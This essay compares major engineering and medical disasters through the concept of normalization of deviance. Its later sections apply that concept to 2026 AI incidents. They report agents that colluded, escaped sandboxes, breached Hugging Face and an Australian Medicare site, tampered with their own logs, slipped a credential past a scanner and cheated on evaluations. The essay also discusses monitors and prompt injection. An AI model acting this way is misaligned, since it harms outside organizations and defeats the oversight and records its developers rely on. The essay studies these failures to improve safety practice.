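Drug cabinets present the same difficulty. These computerized cupboards normally release a drug only after a pharmacist has reviewed the order, but nurses can override this step when they need something urgently. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, went to fetch the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient awaiting a scan. Vaught typed "VE" into the cabinet, which listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. She used the override and took out vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, including those used for breathing. Murphey died the next day.

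Vaught said that overrides were routine at Vanderbilt, and that Murphey's care alone had involved at least 20 in three days. If so, a supervisor could learn almost nothing from an override about whether a patient was in danger. Other signs were far more unusual. Vecuronium comes as a powder that has to be mixed, whereas Versed is a liquid, and the cap of the vial carried a warning that the drug causes paralysis. Vaught admitted that she had not checked the vial properly. A jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide in 2022, and she received three years' probation.

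The prosecution punished one override out of a great many, the only one anyone outside the hospital had heard about. A more useful response was to make the error less likely. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American charity, now recommends that cabinets require at least five letters of a drug's name during an override. A nurse who types "VERSE" can't be offered vecuronium, however often the hospital uses the override.

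## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the five cases on the four questions drawn from Vaughan's concept. The 737 MAX has two rows because Boeing approved MCAS and postponed the alert repair for different reasons.

| Case | Standard beforehand | Anomaly people saw | Who explained it, and how | Safe outcomes behind the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX: MCAS | FAA guidance that no single failure should be catastrophic | A test pilot took more than ten seconds to react, with a "catastrophic" result | Boeing's engineers: trained crews react in about four seconds | None, as the MAX had not yet flown |
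| 737 MAX: AoA disagree alert | An approved design in which the alert worked on every aircraft | Tests showed it did not work on most of them | Boeing: pilots can fly safely without it | A few months of service, which nobody is known to have cited |
| Deepwater Horizon | No written pass mark, though the crew expected zero pressure | 1,400 psi on the drill pipe | Transocean's drillers, according to BP's witnesses: a "bladder effect" | Earlier wells, if the drillers really had seen this before |
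| Therac-25 | The prescribed dose | Burned patients, and up to 40 error messages a day | AECL: the machine cannot overdose anyone. Operators: the messages are routine | Years of apparently normal treatment |
| Bristol | No agreed limit, only the national average | A death rate about twice that average | The surgeons: sicker patients and a few complex procedures | None, because the babies' deaths were visible |
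| Mid Staffordshire | The trust's own nursing budget, and the national death rate | Unfilled posts, complaints and an HSMR of 127 | Managers: poor coding. Reviewers: "predictable" deaths | None, though outside bodies took comfort from each other's approval |

The last column is nearly empty because only the Therac-25 had a long run of apparently safe outcomes that people demonstrably used as an argument. This weakens the view that these cases repeat Challenger, since the process Vaughan describes depends on harmless repetition.

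In each case, someone also offered an explanation that let the work continue, then accepted a check that was unlikely to prove the explanation wrong. The Macondo crew repeated its test on a pipe that was probably blocked. AECL's engineers spent a day trying to reproduce a fault that appeared only when someone typed quickly. Mid Staffordshire asked its own consultants whether the deaths were predictable, and Boeing tested pilots' reactions without the alarms that a broken sensor would set off.

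### Pressure, secrecy and past success

The three mechanisms that Vaughan found at NASA are spread unevenly across the cases. "Absent" here means absent from the surviving record.

| Case | Schedule pressure | Structural secrecy | Success as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Documented | Documented | Absent from the main decisions |
| Deepwater Horizon | Documented for the planning, inferred for the test | Documented | Inferred from one disputed remark |
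| Therac-25 | Absent | Documented, alongside some concealment | Documented |
| Bristol | Mostly absent | Documented nationally, weak inside the hospital | Absent |
| Mid Staffordshire | Documented | Documented | Absent |

The Bristol and Therac-25 cases suggest that an organization can tolerate harm for years without much schedule pressure, which people usually blame for accidents. The Bristol inquiry rejected lack of money as the explanation. AECL may have been under commercial pressure that isn't in the public record. Even where the pressure is certain, its effect varies. Boeing's training target clearly shaped what it told pilots, but cost explains little about how the Macondo crew handled its test.

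Structural secrecy appears in some form in every case, but that is less significant than it sounds, because any large organization divides up its information and an investigator who looks for a gap after an accident will find one. The gap matters if filling it would probably have changed a decision. The argument that it would have is strong for the MAX, because the international review panel thought fully informed FAA staff would probably have examined MCAS separately. It is weaker for Transocean's North Sea near miss, since even a warning from the Deepwater Horizon's own well had little lasting effect on the crew.

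### Which cases fit Vaughan's concept

None of the five cases fits normalization of deviance from beginning to end, but smaller episodes within them fit better. The Therac-25's operators pressed "P" after hundreds of messages that had meant nothing. Managers at Mid Staffordshire went four years without filling all the nursing posts in their own budget. Boeing's factory workers repeatedly broke a written rule about recording removed parts, although Snook's practical drift may describe that better. The deferred AoA alert also comes close, but Boeing accepted the defect within weeks.

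Other labels suit the larger decisions better:

- **Design error:** MCAS's reliance on one sensor, and the Therac-25's software faults.
- **Absent standard:** the Macondo pressure test, and the monitoring of children's heart surgery before Bristol.
- **Concealment:** Boeing's 2013 plan to play down MCAS, and AECL's letter to American hospitals about the Hamilton accident.
- **Openly accepted risk:** the FAA's decision to let the MAX keep flying.

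How a failure is classified affects the remedy. Efforts to prevent gradual drift would not have fixed MCAS, because there had been little drift and the aircraft needed a second sensor. A written pass mark would have helped on the Deepwater Horizon but not at NASA, which had a clear standard for the O-rings and relaxed it.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, see the MAX as a much closer match. They group it with Challenger and the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, and describe all three as long periods of drift in which warnings accumulated. Boeing did judge each change to MCAS acceptable, as they say, but it made those judgements before the aircraft entered service, so a run of harmless flights can't have produced them.

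They also add a fourth mechanism, the erosion of independent oversight. This fits the MAX well, since the FAA handed most of the certification plans to Boeing's own staff, but it doesn't fit Bristol, where no outside body had taken responsibility for monitoring the surgery in the first place.

### Differences in the harm

A sudden accident forces a decision. The FAA grounded the MAX, reluctantly, three days after the second crash. At Bristol and Mid Staffordshire the harm showed up in death rates. Each death had a plausible medical explanation, so no single one forced anyone to stop. The Therac-25 falls between these cases, because its overdoses were sudden but the hospitals couldn't always connect a burn with the machine. Where harm is statistical, someone outside the unit needs to set the alarm limit in advance, because the people inside can always explain the latest case.

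The cases also differ in that O-ring damage kept returning at NASA, while the Deepwater Horizon crew had one bad test. NASA's engineers had no readings from the O-rings during a flight and learned what had happened only when the boosters came back, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes. They then had weeks to analyse and debate the damage. The Deepwater Horizon crew had live readings but only about three hours. A group facing a recurring anomaly needs a record of its original standard and of every exception it has made, while a drilling crew needs to know before the test what a failure looks like and whom to call.

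The people who died were sometimes inside the organization and sometimes outside it. Sedlar and colleagues suggest that this affects how industries manage danger. Oil and nuclear workers face the hazard themselves and tend to plan for it, while hospital staff deal with dangers that mostly threaten other people and tend to react. That may be true of whole industries, but personal exposure did not stop the Deepwater Horizon's crew from misreading the pressure test. Their presence on the rig is good evidence that they believed the well was sealed, since few people would knowingly stay on a rig that was about to explode. The same inference doesn't work for an executive in an office or a surgeon whose patient carries the risk.

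Outsiders also have less chance to refuse the risk. Passengers on the MAX could not see the FAA's forecast, and the parents at Bristol depended on the surgeons' account of their own results.

### The evidence for the concept

Most of the evidence for normalization of deviance consists of accident stories retold with the theory in mind. The 2023 review by Sedlar and colleagues narrowed 147 search results to 33 papers. By their count, 21 relied on secondary data and seven more were case studies, which leaves about half a dozen with new observations. These include interviews in which experienced pilots described getting used to bad weather, and a study of train drivers who drove some entire journeys under caution signals. Both are believable examples of people getting used to a warning, but neither shows an organization changing its own standard.

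The review combined the papers into a framework with seven parts:

- the normalization of risk, meaning that people gradually stop noticing a danger
- production pressure
- the design of procedures and workplaces
- leadership
- culture
- a lack of negative consequences
- the response to early warnings

Risk normalization leads to deviation, and deviation that causes no harm reinforces risk normalization. The organizational factors speed up or slow down this cycle. One person coded all the papers, and the researchers call the result "preliminary and untested".

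How they found the papers is a bigger limitation. They searched for the phrases "normalization of deviance" and "risk normalization" and removed papers that discussed neither. That is a sensible way to learn how writers use the idea, but it can't show how often the idea is right, because papers by investigators who blamed an accident on something else would seldom appear in the search. They also had to leave out 20 papers whose full text they could not obtain.

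They treat risk normalization as a central step in their framework, but it appeared in only three of 14 papers on healthcare, compared with eight of nine on the process industries. They suggest that medicine's habit of blaming individuals keeps the subject hidden. It is at least as likely that healthcare writers use "normalization of deviance" in a simpler sense, to describe staff who routinely skip a rule because the equipment or the workload makes it hard to follow.

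Barkett and colleagues overstate the review's findings when they say it found consistent evidence of their four mechanisms in every sector it examined. The review included one paper on nuclear power and two on aviation, and it did not test whether any mechanism caused anything.

There still seems to be no published test of the whole framework. The University of Aberdeen, where the review originated, describes interviews with frontline workers and an analysis of real incidents that is meant to validate the framework, but gives no results for either. An analysis of incidents alone would not answer the main question, because similar workplaces without incidents might have had as much production pressure and as many broken rules.

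More recent studies of workers bear on parts of the theory. *Occupational health and safety culture in coal mining*, a survey in Türkiye, found lower safety awareness among underground miners than among surface and workshop staff, and presents this as support for the idea that long exposure dulls people's sense of danger. The result might support that idea, but underground miners may also differ in training, supervision or the kind of person who takes the job, and a comparison of two groups can't show that anyone's awareness has declined. *The realities of procedure deviance* (Mendoza, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses qualitative methods to examine the gap between "work-as-imagined", the job as the procedure describes it, and "work-as-done", the job as people do it.

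Vaughan's theory predicts that each harmless exception will make the next, larger exception easier to approve. Experiments best support one step in this process, which is that people tend to judge a lucky escape as a success. Nobody seems to have measured the whole process across an industry. A proper test would start with written standards and follow many organizations over time, including those that never have an accident.

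### Hindsight and selection

In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that telling people how a historical event turned out made that outcome seem more likely, and that they were largely unaware of the effect. Accident investigators always know the outcome. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, an article on drift in healthcare, calls it a "seemingly universal truth" that early warning signals come to light after a major accident. If so, we learn very little from finding one. An investigator could probably find worried emails about every large engineering project, including those that went well.

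The best reply is to use records from before the accident. Vaughan said in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that she had to call the managers' rule violations "alleged" and go back through the history of NASA's decisions to understand them. Someone who simply projected the disaster backwards would not have found the mixed and weak signals in that history. The five cases have good records of this kind too. A Boeing engineer asked about the single sensor in 2015, Bolsin wrote about the death rate in 1990, and the Deepwater Horizon's instruments recorded the 1,400 psi.

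Such records prove that somebody saw the problem, but not that it stood out from the other matters that person was handling. To show that, an investigator would also need the concerns that came to nothing. This objection applies least to the pressure reading, because the men argued about it at length that evening.

The objection that these cases are a selected sample is harder to answer. Barkett and colleagues say they chose their cases for the quality of the records, and that the cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. The five cases here have the same limitation, since all of them became famous because people died. If schedule pressure was equally strong before 500 successes, we can't conclude much from finding it before five disasters.

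Comparisons with people who stopped are more useful, especially when they faced much the same problem:

- Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46 tanker.
- China, Britain and several other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did.
- The Vancouver clinic added its own interlock to the Therac-25.
- Four of the men on duty for the Macondo blowout had stopped the pumps and closed the same well in March.
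- NASA halted shuttle flights over a cracked fuel duct while it kept flying with damaged O-rings.

The last two comparisons are the most interesting because the organization and its pressures were much the same both times. The March kick came during drilling, when crews expect kicks, and the cracked duct could clearly have destroyed the shuttle. In April the crew believed it had already proved the well safe, and NASA believed it understood the O-rings. So pressure to continue can't be the whole explanation. People's existing beliefs about the danger seem to have mattered at least as much. But these are only a handful of comparisons, picked afterwards, and the tanker may have been safer just because the Air Force was a different customer.

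### Who decides what counts as deviance

An analyst who already knows the outcome can look for a rule that people broke, and in most workplaces will find one. *Compliance and initiative*, a study of people who make radioactive drugs for medical scans, describes operators who did not fully trust their automated equipment and added their own rules to deal with leaks, such as making grooves in certain vials. An audit would record these as departures from the procedure. If a patient had been hurt, an investigator might have cited the grooves as evidence of normalized deviance, even though the operators had introduced them to prevent problems.

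A case should count as normalization of deviance only if people departed from a standard set before the trouble began. This rule excludes much of the Macondo pressure test and most of Bristol, which people often want to include, but without it the term could describe almost any accident. Vaughan later compared NASA with American air traffic control, where controllers can recognize a deviation while it is happening because they must keep aircraft a set distance apart, often three or five nautical miles.

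The label "normalization of deviance" can also make misconduct sound like something that happened to people. Barkett and colleagues contrast Vaughan's account with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers break a safety rule when they expect to gain more than they lose. They write, correctly, that normalization "does not require villains", but an accident can involve both normalization and deliberate wrongdoing. For example, the Boeing employees who planned in 2013 to play down MCAS put their motive in writing.

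Vaughan would answer that sincerity has to be established by investigation. She concluded that NASA's managers believed in their decisions after she checked what they knew and which rules applied. Anyone who applies her conclusion to other managers without doing that work is assuming they were sincere without evidence.

Some later versions of the theory also make a different claim about people's state of mind. *Adverse Moral Selection*, an article on the clinical workforce, says normalization is driven psychologically by "moral disengagement", in which decent people switch off their self-criticism and can then take part in harm without distress. This differs from Vaughan's account, because people who have to switch off self-criticism have, at some level, noticed something to criticize, while the engineers she studied thought they were doing the job properly.

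The article also discusses which clinicians stay in their jobs. This suggests that a group can also become more tolerant of deviance without any individual getting used to it, if the staff who object most strongly keep leaving. A hospital could look for this pattern in its exit interviews. It would need a different remedy, because retraining the staff who stayed would not bring back those who objected.

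### Rival explanations

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that some accidents are unavoidable, even when nobody has relaxed a standard, in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and too quickly for anyone to intervene. The Therac-25's data-entry fault fits this reasonably well, but the Therac-20's interlocks had made the same fault harmless, so the deaths were avoidable even if software errors were not. The psychologist James Reason was more optimistic. He called hidden weaknesses "resident pathogens" and argued that organizations can find and fix them before they combine with someone's mistake. His idea fits all five cases, but it is broad enough to fit nearly any accident.

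Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) is closer to Vaughan. Dekker argues that organizations under competitive pressure move toward danger in small steps, each reasonable to the people taking it, and that this can happen without anything breaking or anyone violating a rule. One of his examples is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed in January 2000, killing 88 people, after a poorly lubricated screw mechanism in the tail wore out. The manufacturer originally recommended lubricating that type of mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1996 the airline's interval was about 2,550 hours, with the FAA's approval, so mechanics could follow the current rule and still lubricate the part far less often than first recommended. Dekker's account explains moving standards better than a search for rule-breaking does, but it explains less about cases like MCAS, where most of the danger came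 from one redesign.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins explains Macondo better than either drift or normalization does. In *Disastrous Decisions* (2012), he argues that the crew treated the pressure test as a way to confirm that the well was sealed, so they kept testing until they got a result that agreed. He also argues that the well's defences failed together because people relied on each one to make up for the others. His account explains how experienced people could dismiss a clear pressure reading in a single evening, which Vaughan's slower process can't explain.

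In Lawrence Heimann's account, which Sedlar and colleagues describe, an organization that fears causing an accident at first pays for extra precautions. After a long period without accidents, the precautions begin to look wasteful, so the organization cuts them until something fails. Investigators could check for this pattern in budgets and inspection schedules, without guessing what anyone believed. The theory fits NASA and Alaska Airlines fairly well, but not Bristol, which never had a safe period to become complacent about.

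## Which mechanisms appear in AI development

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI model that can run programs and use other software with little supervision. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. The incident is unusually well documented, which makes it a good case to examine for schedule pressure, structural secrecy and the treatment of past success as evidence of safety.

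OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the breach began during ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill that the agents were taking with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these 198 tasks turned an internal file service into a message board, shared ways of reaching the internet, and got into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack. They could already produce the test's answers by cheating, and were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked so that it would accept those answers.

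### Schedule pressure

Competition has already changed one company's written rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The safeguards a model needs don't depend on how close the nearest rival is, though there is a case for the change, since a careful company that stops may lose its lead to a careless one. Anthropic changed its rule openly, so this is an accepted risk rather than gradual drift, but it is strong evidence of competitive pressure.

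On the other side, developers have stopped work several times:

- **August 2026:** OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.
- **August 2026:** Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.
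- **September 2026:** OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.
- **September 2026:** Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

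These decisions cost money. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing for its investigation of the breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the models it monitors. That expense continues as long as the monitoring does, and if Heimann is right about how organizations treat precautions, it will start to look wasteful after a year or two without an incident.

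The pauses show that AI companies can stop when they find a problem. But NASA also halted shuttle flights when it saw a clear danger, and it kept flying with problems that seemed ambiguous. All of OpenAI's pauses listed here followed an obvious failure or a worrying test result. Its response to a less obvious warning is a better test of whether it normalizes deviance.

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the message board and moving through the network. Stopping would have meant losing one test run. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the on-call staff advised that stopping wasn't necessary. The report doesn't explain why. The staff may have been under schedule pressure, or signs of hacking may have looked routine because the agents were supposed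 to be hacking something.

OpenAI also restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, two days after it opened a security incident over damage to the file service. It had blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service. The agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI's repair resembles AECL's repair of the Therac-25's switches, which fixed a real weakness without showing that it had caused the overdose. The quick restart might be explained by a deadline or by ordinary confidence in the repair.

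Since then OpenAI has adopted a rule that should make it easier to act on ambiguous warnings. When a severe alert arrives, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, the opposite of what happened the night before the Challenger launch. However, OpenAI still decides which alerts count as severe. In a separate post about speeding up its research, it also promised to slow or stop whenever continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", but it would judge that risk itself.

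Schedule pressure therefore carries over only partly to AI development. It has shaped at least one developer's policy, but nobody has shown that it determined how OpenAI handled the warnings before the breach.

### Structural secrecy

A second incident is useful because the information had to pass from a company to a government. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files behind an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The agency Services Australia runs the site. The dates below come from OpenAI's reports and from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which uses emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament in November.

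| Date (2026) | Who knew what | Who did not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | | |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July security incident |
| 27 June | On-call responders linked the board to an ExploitGym run | The same leaders |
| 5 July | Those leaders learned that someone had taken control of the file service | They still did not know about the board or why it mattered |
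| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI did not know its own agents were responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face | The public, until the next day |
| **Medicare** | | |
| 19 June | Apparently nobody noticed the breach | OpenAI and the Australian government |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded it | The Australian government |
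| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | The agency's staff, who saw the email the next day |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials were told | The public, until 24 September |

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI staff had seen the two most important facts six weeks before the attack: agents were communicating when they shouldn't have been, and they could reach the internet. If the leaders had known this on 5 July, they would have had good reason to keep the evaluations closed until they understood the message board. Instead, they treated the incident mainly as a compromised file service. OpenAI accepts that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

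It is a fairly pure example of structural secrecy, because there is no sign that the team or the responders hid anything. OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of agent behaviour staff must report upwards, which teams must take part in the response, and who can pause the work. The last item suggests that it was previously unclear who had that authority.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

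OpenAI took about 55 days to find the Medicare breach, in a review of billions of agent runs, and another 29 days to tell Australia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, OpenAI's email went to a public address for security tips, which attracted hoaxes and which staff checked once a day. Services Australia did not confirm the weakness until 15 September, and senior officials did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

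Nobody knew about the breach for the first 55 days, so that period was not a failure to share information. Australia's systems had missed the breach too, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is investigating why. The next 29 days are much harder to excuse, because the weakness stayed open while OpenAI knew about it and Services Australia did not. An earlier warning would almost certainly have changed what the agency did.

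Even the warning that arrived was hard to use. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" that its model had found and used, and offered a briefing. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September. Halliburton had similarly sent its foam results to BP in a form that did not make their importance clear.

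Concealment is a possible explanation but not an especially good one, because OpenAI reported the breach before anyone else had found it. On 16 September it published six reports of misbehaving models and left this breach out. Its policy puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", partly for security reasons. Delaying public disclosure makes sense, since announcing an open weakness invites others to use it, but that is no reason to delay telling the website's owner. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the files "not particularly sensitive", so the delay did less damage than it might have.

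According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's cases involved three organizations and misconfigured evaluations going back to April, and that Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July. The earliest case was therefore not public for at least three months.

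Some tests also involve outside evaluators, which adds a boundary between companies like those at Macondo. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving the evaluation firm Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face breach. That doesn't establish whether the evaluator or the developer was supposed to notice when a test reached a real system.

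By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The notices show that OpenAI is now looking for such activity and reporting it. But these organizations had depended on OpenAI to discover what its agents had done to them, as hospitals depended on AECL to learn about overdoses elsewhere.

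Outside investigators have filled only part of the gap. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. But Forlini reports that OpenAI limited them to events from 7 to 13 July, while the web version of their report gives a period starting on 26 June. Both periods exclude the late May sighting, which leaves OpenAI's own review to explain why that sighting never reached the right people.

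The investigators also found that some agents tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions so that the scoring system would accept their cheating. During a separate intrusion into OpenAI's network, agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios. NASA had no comparable problem, since its engineers could inspect the burned O-rings that came back from flights. An AI developer may have to consider that the system under test has altered the evidence. This problem is distinct from divided responsibilities and requires logs that the agents can't reach.

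Structural secrecy carries over to AI development. Vaughan's explanation fits the weeks before the Hugging Face breach about as well as it fits the missing temperature warning in NASA's briefings. In both AI cases, better information would probably have changed a decision.

### Success as evidence

In December 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to companies that let AI models take important actions even though the models do not reliably follow instructions. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model reads, which is called prompt injection. Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies become less careful or remove human checks. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes Rehberger's conclusion that "organizations confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

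The reasoning he criticizes is bad. If an AI assistant reads a million ordinary emails without trouble, that shows almost nothing about how it would handle a malicious one, because none of them tested the defence. Attackers can also wait until a company has given the assistant access to something valuable, so a clean record from before then may be a poor guide to what happens afterwards.

It is less clear how many companies reason this way. The passage Willison quotes doesn't identify any company, product or decision. A company might remove a human check because nothing has gone wrong, which would be treating success as evidence of safety, but it might also remove the check because it was slow and customers disliked it.

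OpenAI's sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it tests models, may be an example. Earlier models usually stopped trying when a sandbox blocked them, while newer ones kept looking for a way out. Years of good behaviour by the less persistent models would have made the sandboxes look more secure than they were, much as the Therac-20's interlocks made its software look safe. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published any discussion in which someone cited the sandboxes' record to defend them.

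A related feedback did occur during training. OpenAI found that some agents had received high rewards after exploiting weaknesses in their environment, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. In one case, an agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate. This looks a bit like normalization of deviance, except that OpenAI discovered much of the behaviour only when reviewing the records after the attack.

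OpenAI's autumn testing counts against the mechanism. During the September pause, OpenAI directed teams of agents to try to break out of its research environments, instead of relying on the absence of further incidents. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training, and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The claim is narrow, but it is based on attempts to get past the defences.

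Outsiders have done less to check the repairs. In October, METR and Redwood reported several more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

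### The long-horizon model: repaired or accepted?

On 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed an earlier problem with a different kind of work. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods, which some employees had been using internally.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its results on a public website, as the benchmark's instructions required. Other people used its method in their own record-setting entries, so what people saw was a useful contribution to a public competition. In another case, the model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner.

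OpenAI paused access to the model after the first case, which it could easily have dismissed. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that looks at a whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. NASA made no comparable attempt to fix the O-rings before Challenger.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. It reports that they caught "considerably more" of the bad actions and that those they missed were "all judged to be low-severity". Its examples make that label doubtful. In one, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to access some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop. The command failed only because it timed out, so calling it low-severity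 judges a near miss by its result.

OpenAI repaired part of the anomaly and accepted the rest. The original standard was that the model should stay inside its limits, but after access resumed, OpenAI offered the reassurance that it had seen no "serious circumvention" for several weeks. NASA had similarly gone from requiring that no gas reach the ring to accepting limited erosion. Unlike NASA, OpenAI had changed the system first, and an organization can reasonably tolerate small failures if it sets the limit beforehand and keeps to it.

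OpenAI's post doesn't show whether it did. The post omits the date and length of the pause, the number of cases replayed and missed, who judged their severity, and what would have counted as serious. The replays also could not reproduce every situation exactly, so a model might have behaved better in some of them by chance. Without knowing how many sessions the model ran in those several weeks, nobody can calculate how much evidence the clean record provides.

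Users may also become a weak point. When the monitor stops a session, the user can review what happened and continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI says its first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. Fewer false alarms should help users take the real ones seriously. But if most alerts are still false, users may start clicking through them, much as the Therac-25's operators pressed "P".

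OpenAI's fix was also too narrow. The company had learned that a persistent model could break out of a sandbox, yet its monitoring of models' written reasoning still focused on internal coding work and did not cover all research runs. OpenAI believes its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably slightly optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this attack. But even a cruder monitor on the ExploitGym runs would have had weeks of unusual messages to detect.

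It has not been proven that AI developers treat past success as evidence of safety. OpenAI's remark about several quiet weeks fits that pattern, but the company offered it alongside new safeguards and tests, and it may not have influenced the decision to restore access. The internal record of who approved that decision and why would show whether it did.

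## Whether AI anomalies resemble engineering anomalies

People who accept an anomaly need a way to tell how much of it is too much. NASA's engineers had one for the O-rings, at least in theory. They knew that hot gas was burning the rubber, and they could measure the depth of each burn and compare it with a calculated limit. This is failure physics, an understood mechanism of failure with variables that people can measure and a margin they can state. The O-ring limit had a weak basis, but anyone could check it, and later damage showed that it was wrong.

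AI developers mostly have to judge three kinds of anomaly. A model may deceive people, take actions they didn't authorize, or score well without doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

| Anomaly | Mechanism | What people can measure | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-ring erosion | Partly understood: hot gas reached the ring through the putty | Depth of rubber lost | 0.090 inches calculated, 0.095 survived in a test |
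| Reward hacking | Fairly well understood: training rewards the score, however the model gets it | Share of attempts in which reviewers detect cheating | No agreed figure |
| Deception | Partly understood: competing goals in training can favour it | Share of tests in which the model hides or distorts something | No agreed figure |
| Action beyond authorization | Partly understood, and different from model to model | Boundary crossings that appear in the logs | No agreed figure |

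Developers can therefore count many anomalies but have no known safety margin to judge them against. A company can find that its model cheats on 5 percent of tasks without knowing whether that rate is dangerous, or whether the same behavior would do serious damage on a different kind of task.

### When cheating changes the measurement

METR (2026) had trouble even with the counting when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

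| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

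None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that steals an answer might also have been able to work it out, so counting the theft as a failure may understate the model's ability. Counting it as a success mostly measures how good the model is at finding leaks. The test was already weak in this range because only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. Cheating made the test much less reliable, whereas burns on an O-ring did not affect the tools engineers used to measure them.

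METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other models, based on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI supplied. That seems reasonable, but METR had to set aside its own measurement and rely partly on OpenAI's.

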